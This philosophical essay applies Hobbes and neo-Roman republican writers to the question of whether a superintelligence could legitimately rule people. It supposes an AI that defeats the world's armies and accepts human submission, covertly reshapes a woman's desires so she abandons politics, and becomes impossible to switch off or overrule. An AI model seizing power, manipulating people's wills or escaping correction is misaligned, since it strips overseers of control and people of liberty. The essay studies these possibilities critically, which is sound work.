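Somebody has to write the rules that an automated system follows. If a bank's managers design a system to decide who gets a loan, and customers can neither influence nor challenge it, the system carries out the managers' will. Automation reduces domination only if citizens have an equal say in adopting the system, can contest its decisions, and can accept the factors it takes into account. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that the systems behind online advertising and social media already fail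 these conditions. He gives the example of a man shopping for an engagement ring who hides his searches so that advertisements do not spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of what a company could do. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, finds domination even in AI systems that seem more harmless, because people increasingly depend on them for their basic liberties.

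A superintelligence could run the courts without favouritism, and its decisions might be more consistent than any human judge's, but Sparks and Jayaram's case for automation depends on the machine having no will. They also say that something is lost when a machine passes sentence, because people can blame and resent a judge but not an automated process. In a footnote they add that this would not hold for a highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will", a possibility they set aside as remote. If such an AI could deserve blame, it could presumably also dominate people.

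Their argument and Rost's are therefore compatible. The red-light camera is like the cannon in Harrington's reply to Hobbes, which fires only when somebody answerable to the people fires it. A superintelligence that ran the courts would have to decide what "reasonable suspicion" means, as the police officer does now, and nobody could overrule it. Automation was meant to remove that discretion, but the superintelligence would bring it back with fewer limits than any official has had.

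### A thousand years

Carter and Kramer measure freedom by how likely people are to go unhindered. They may therefore have reason to worry even about a superintelligence that almost never interferes, because a small risk of interference adds up if its power lasts long enough.

Suppose, to use an invented number, that the superintelligence has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of seriously interfering with humanity, independently of what it did in other years. The chance that it interferes at least once in 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent. Someone who lives for 80 years has only about an 8 per cent chance of seeing it happen, so each generation could reasonably feel safe even though humanity was more likely than not to suffer serious interference within the 1,000 years.

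Given these numbers, a very gentle superintelligence could also be a serious threat to freedom on the probability view. The neo-Roman writers did not have to consider one ruler who lasted so long. Sidney worried that good kings had bad sons. A superintelligence might have no heirs, which would remove that danger, but its subjects could not rely on its death to end its rule.

The 63 per cent figure assumes that the risk is the same each year and independent of what happened in earlier years. But a superintelligence's character might be settled when it is built. If there is a 1 per cent chance that its builders get it wrong and it eventually turns on people, and otherwise it never does, the total risk is 1 per cent however long it rules. The yearly risk might also shrink as people learned to maintain it. If it started at 0.1 per cent and fell by a hundredth of its value each year, the total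 risk would never reach 10 per cent.

Carter and Kramer would also have to ask how free people would be without the superintelligence. Human governments are practically certain to interfere seriously with their subjects many times in 1,000 years. By this measure, people under the superintelligence could easily be freer than people under human rulers, unless its one interference was irreversible. People have recovered from bad kings by deposing or outliving them, but they could not depose or outlive a superintelligence.

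## Does Hobbes's defence of absolute power extend to a superintelligence?

Hobbes thought that subjects had no right to depose even a bad king, so he would not have objected to a superintelligence merely because nobody could depose it. But two of his theories bear on such a power, one about what liberty is and the other about why people should accept a ruler with unlimited power over them. A reader can accept either theory without the other. Rutherforth, the Cambridge professor, for example, defined liberty much as Hobbes did but still preferred a nation that governed itself.

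Hobbes's definition of liberty applies unchanged to a superintelligence, because it does not depend on who could hinder people or how easily. If a superintelligence can stop every wedding and stops none, everybody who wants to marry is free to. His justification of absolute power is harder to extend, because it depends on facts about human beings and their rulers. Hobbes did not discuss thinking machines in *Leviathan*, so readers have to infer his view of them from what he wrote about people, animals and God.

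### Changing what people want

Suppose a woman wants to be mayor of her town, and a superintelligence doesn't want her to be. It never forbids her, threatens her or lies to her. But it understands her better than she understands herself, and for a year it arranges what she reads and whom she meets, until she finds politics dull. By then she no longer wants to stand for election, though nobody has stopped her.

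If a machine causes some of a person's desires, she has lost no liberty by Hobbes's definition. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects* he says that liberty belongs to a person and not to the person's will, and consists in finding "no stop" in doing what one is inclined to do. He compares voluntary actions to water, which runs down its channel both freely and necessarily. Every desire has a cause, and the chain of causes goes back to God, without whose will people can have "no passion, nor appetite to anything", yet Hobbes thought that people were free. If God can cause all of a person's desires without reducing her liberty, a machine that causes a few of them does not reduce it either. Hobbes did not draw this conclusion about machines, but his definition allows it.

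Berlin amends Hobbes by requiring that every option be open, whether or not the person wants to take it. This gives the same result, because all the woman's options are still open and she could put her name forward tomorrow.

Hobbes wanted sovereigns to shape their subjects' wills and opinions. In the second part of *Leviathan*, he says that people give the sovereign so much strength that the terror of it enables him "to form the wills of them all". The sovereign also decides which doctrines people may teach and who examines books before publication, because men's actions come from their opinions. A king in 1651 had to do this through censorship and preaching that were much the same for everyone, whereas a superintelligence could influence each person separately.

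A follower of Hobbes can reply that parents, friends and advertisers shape our desires too, and that if this took away liberty, nobody would ever have been free. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a free person's desires must have no cause. But Sidney complained of living at another's will, and the woman does so more completely than his slave, who at least wanted things his master had not chosen for him. Parents and advertisers have rivals, and a child can grow up to reject what her parents taught her, whereas the superintelligence has no rival and could change the woman's mind again if her old ambition came back. Unlike Hobbes's definition, the neo-Roman view can explain why she is unfree.

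Hobbes could say that the superintelligence had harmed her in some other way, but his account of value makes this difficult. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* he says that people call good whatever they desire, and she is getting what she desires. He does set one limit. In chapter 14 he says that if a man seems to give up the right to resist someone who comes to kill him, we should assume he did not understand his own words. So if a superintelligence made people long to die at its hands, their promise not to resist would still be void.

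A promise to obey a superintelligence in everything else would presumably bind people, since Hobbes thought even a promise made at sword-point was binding. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, object that under his theory people obey because they need to survive, so nobody can tell their tacit consent from submission under necessity. Telling the two apart would be harder still if the ruler could also make people want to consent.

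### Equals, and a ruler made of people

Hobbes's argument for a sovereign starts from equality. In chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind*, he says that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others. He thought people's minds were even more equal than their bodies, because practical judgement comes from experience, which everyone gains equally in equal time. Since nobody is safe, everyone has reason to strike first and to master as many others as he can. To escape this, people agree to set up one ruler over them all.

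People would not be equal in strength to a superintelligence that no plot or alliance could overcome. They would not be equal to it in prudence either if it could run thousands of copies of itself and pool what they learned, because it would gain more experience than they could in the same time. People would still be one another's equals, so they would still need a ruler to keep the peace among them. But their equality also explains why they have to choose that ruler by agreement, since none of them is strong enough to take the position alone. A superintelligence would be strong enough to take it without their agreement.

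Hobbes's ruler also draws his power from his subjects, who confer their strength on him and serve as his soldiers, judges and tax collectors. In *The Handover*, which treats states and corporations as forerunners of AI, Runciman (2023) describes Hobbes's state as a kind of robot built from living people who join willingly. Hobbes introduced it as an "artificial man" and compared it to a watch. But Runciman doubts the historian George Dyson's suggestion that Hobbes was imagining a thinking machine. The state in *Leviathan* is much stronger than any person but no cleverer. Hobbes thought that groups were usually stupider than their members, and he designed a state that would work even with a fool in charge.

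For Hobbes, intelligence gives nobody a right to rule. *The ASI Leviathan*, a blog post by christiantranshumanism, starts from Hobbes and concludes that a superintelligence must rule if humans are to flourish. But in chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that people fall into civil war partly because so many of them think themselves "wiser and abler to govern" than the rest. A superintelligence really would be abler, but Hobbes wanted a ruler whom everybody would obey, and a foolish ruler with an army could meet that requirement.

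Hobbes's human ruler depends on his subjects, because he has no army if enough of them stop obeying. A superintelligence whose factories and weapons ran themselves would not depend on people in this way, and human rulers who controlled one might not either. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* predicts that governments will run the first superintelligences, and warns that "things could go very, very badly" when Hobbes's Leviathan acquires such a brain. Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but disastrous future in which AI no smarter than humans concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

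Under Hobbes's theory, subjects would owe the same obedience to a government that no longer needed them, because their duty never depended on being needed. But Hobbes would lose his main reason for expecting absolute rulers to be mild, which is that they need their subjects.

Hobbes's theory also distinguishes sharply between an AI that people can limit and one that they cannot. He says that a king whose power others can limit is only their minister, and so is a ruler whom others appoint for a fixed time, such as a Roman dictator. An AI that people could switch off would be a minister too, however clever it was. Chung and Schiff write about AI of this sort, which they treat as a means for governments and companies to exercise power. They leave to later work the idea that an AI might itself be a party to the social contract. They take from Hobbes the principle that somebody must be clearly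 responsible for the outcome of a decision. Only an AI that nobody could limit might be a sovereign in Hobbes's sense, and whether it was one would depend on how it dealt with people.

### If it accepts our submission

Suppose a superintelligence defeats the world's armies and tells people they may live and go about freely if they promise to obey it. They promise, and it protects them. In Hobbes's terms, it is now a sovereign by conquest, with the same rights over them that David had over Uriah.

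People might also submit without saying so. In chapter 14, Hobbes says that silence, actions and even a failure to act can be signs of a contract, if they show clearly enough what a person wills. Someone who relied on the superintelligence's protection for years might therefore have agreed to obey it. Or governments might submit on everyone's behalf. Hobbes says that when a defeated king makes himself subject to his conqueror, the king's subjects then owe the conqueror obedience. By this rule, governments that surrendered to a superintelligence could bind billions of people who had never promised to obey it.

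Hobbes always describes the sovereign as a man or an assembly of men, but his reasons do not obviously require this. A conqueror has to understand a promise, accept it and keep people safe, and a superintelligence could do all three. Hobbes comes closest to the question in chapter 19, when he considers a king who sells or leaves his crown to a foreigner. He grants that strangers "do commonly undervalue one another" and that a foreign king may therefore oppress his subjects. He blames this on unskilled rulers, and says the Romans avoided it by giving conquered nations the privileges and even the name of Romans.

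A superintelligence would be skilful, but even a very skilful ruler can place little value on his subjects. A superintelligence also could not easily copy the Romans, who made their subjects into Romans and brought some of them into the Senate.

### If it ignores us

Suppose the superintelligence is just as powerful but has no interest in human promises. It pursues its own projects, asks nobody for obedience and does not answer people who offer it. Hobbes says that we cannot make covenants with animals, because they do not understand us and so cannot accept. The superintelligence would understand us, but if it did not accept, there would still be no covenant.

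Hobbes says we cannot make a covenant with God except through someone to whom God speaks, because we would not otherwise know whether God had accepted it. When rebels claimed to have a covenant with God, he called the claim an evident lie, even in their own consciences. Somebody would probably claim to speak for a superintelligence too.

Without a covenant, people would owe the superintelligence nothing. Hobbes says that every obligation comes from some act of the person who has it, and in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* he traces justice to the rule that people must keep their covenants. They could justly deceive the superintelligence, sabotage it or try to destroy it, as a captive in chains may justly kill his master. But it would do them no injustice by destroying them. They would be like soldiers who surrender without any promise of their lives. Hobbes says in chapter 20 that the victor has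 only put off deciding what to do with such men.

Hobbes would probably not have called it peace to live alongside a superintelligence that had no interest in people, even if it never hurt anyone. He defines war as a known disposition to fight, which lasts as long as there is "no assurance to the contrary". He compares it to bad weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Even if the superintelligence seemed to have no disposition to fight people, they would have no assurance that it would stay uninterested in them, or that it would never want the land they lived on.

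On this point Hobbes is surprisingly close to the neo-Roman writers. He judged peace as they judged liberty, by what other people are ready to do and not only by what they have done. He could therefore agree with Sidney that people whom an overwhelming power leaves alone still lack something important, though he would call it security and Sidney would call it liberty.

The right to attack the superintelligence would be of little use. Striking first makes sense between equals because it may succeed. When people are "manifestly too weak to defend themselves united", Hobbes lets each of them run away or surrender as he thinks best. People facing a superintelligence would have reason to keep obeying their own governments, which could still protect them from one another.

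### If nobody can resist it

In chapter 31 Hobbes gives a short argument for God's right to rule people and make them suffer, and it seems to make submission unnecessary. By nature, he says, everyone had a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. People gave up this right because none of them could enforce it. If there had been "any man of power irresistible", he would have had no reason to give it up, and could have ruled and defended everybody as he saw fit. Hobbes concludes that dominion over all men belongs naturally to those whose power nobody can resist.

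Hobbes applies this reasoning to an imaginary man as well as to God, so it could also apply to a superintelligence. He thinks God has the right to rule because he is omnipotent, not because he made us or is good to us. When Job asked why he was suffering although he had done nothing wrong, God did not accuse him of sin but reminded him who had laid the foundations of the earth. So it would not matter that people had made the superintelligence, or that it was unkind. Luck's comparison between a superintelligence and God, which was awkward for Milton and Sidney, fits Hobbes's argument very well.

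Being artificial would not exclude a superintelligence from Hobbes's defence, since his sovereign is artificial too. He calls the state a "mortal god", and it can die from foreign war or from quarrels at home. A superintelligence that needed electricity and machines could perhaps die as well, in which case its power would not be irresistible as God's is. Hobbes says in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* that, without a government, people discover who is stronger only "by the event of battle", so nobody could be sure that a superintelligence was irresistible without fighting it and losing.

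Even if a superintelligence's power were irresistible, people might have no duty to obey it. In Hobbes's theory a natural right is only a liberty, so its holder does no wrong by using it, but other people need not cooperate. He says that God properly reigns only over those who believe that God has given them commands, with rewards and punishments attached. Stones and animals are in God's power, but Hobbes thinks they are part of God's kingdom only metaphorically. He counts atheists as God's enemies rather than his subjects.

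A superintelligence that gave no orders would have power over people only in the way God has power over stones and animals. If it gave orders and people acknowledged them, they would become its subjects, but only through an act very like the submission of conquered people. So chapter 31 probably implies that an irresistible machine could rule people without wronging them, and that anyone who had not accepted its rule would do it no wrong by resisting.

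### Who would keep the peace?

Hobbes does give a serious reason to want a superintelligence as ruler, because it could stop people from fighting one another. He says that kings are always "in the state and posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. He could tolerate this because kings still kept their subjects at work, which spared ordinary people the misery of life without government. That is much less reassuring now that some states have nuclear weapons. No state is strong enough to keep all the others in order, but a superintelligence could be.

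A superintelligence might also avoid some of the faults that Hobbes admitted in kings. He thought that succession caused more difficulty in a monarchy than under other forms of government, because it may not be clear who is to choose the next king. A superintelligence might never die, and so never need a successor. He also says that bees and ants live together peacefully without a government partly because they do not compete for honour. A superintelligence need not compete with its subjects for honour, or have favourites to enrich at their expense. Since Hobbes thought civil war far worse than anything people in general suffer under a government, he would have accepted a good deal of interference in return for lasting peace.

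But this is a reason to want a power that its holder uses. A superintelligence that stood by while people murdered their neighbours and countries invaded one another would not be keeping the peace. It could keep the peace while interfering very rarely if everyone feared it, perhaps because they had once seen it disarm an army. Its subjects would then have to live in fear of it, at least whenever they thought of breaking the peace.

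Nothing would make a superintelligence go on protecting the people who submitted to it, and by Hobbes's own reasoning this is the best argument against submitting. In chapter 14 of Leviathan, he says that people keep their word only out of fear of what will happen if they break it or pride in not needing to break it. He thinks this pride is too rare to count on, so "the passion to be reckoned upon is fear". A superintelligence would have nothing to fear from the people it ruled. Hobbes also says that where no power can enforce a bargain, whoever performs his part first "does but betray himself to his enemy". People who disarmed and submitted to a superintelligence would be performing their part first.

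People who submit to a king take a similar risk, but a king depends on his subjects' strength, and they may obey someone else if he stops protecting them. A superintelligence could neglect people without weakening itself, and they would have nobody else to turn to if it stopped protecting them.

According to *Digital Democracies Lecture Series Hosts David Runciman*, an account of his talk at the Technical University of Munich, Runciman wants societies to take the checks and balances they apply to governments and corporations and adapt them to AI. On Hobbes's view, such checks would work only as long as people could still overrule the AI.

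Hobbes's advice would therefore depend on whether the superintelligence already existed. A defeated soldier submits because otherwise he will die at once, and people who already lived under a superintelligence might be in the same position. People deciding whether to build one are not in that position, since most have governments that protect them at least fairly well, and Hobbes says in chapter 14 that nobody is bound "to expose himself to prey". They would have a Hobbesian reason to build it only if they expected a terrible war without it and had some reason besides its promises to believe that it would protect them.
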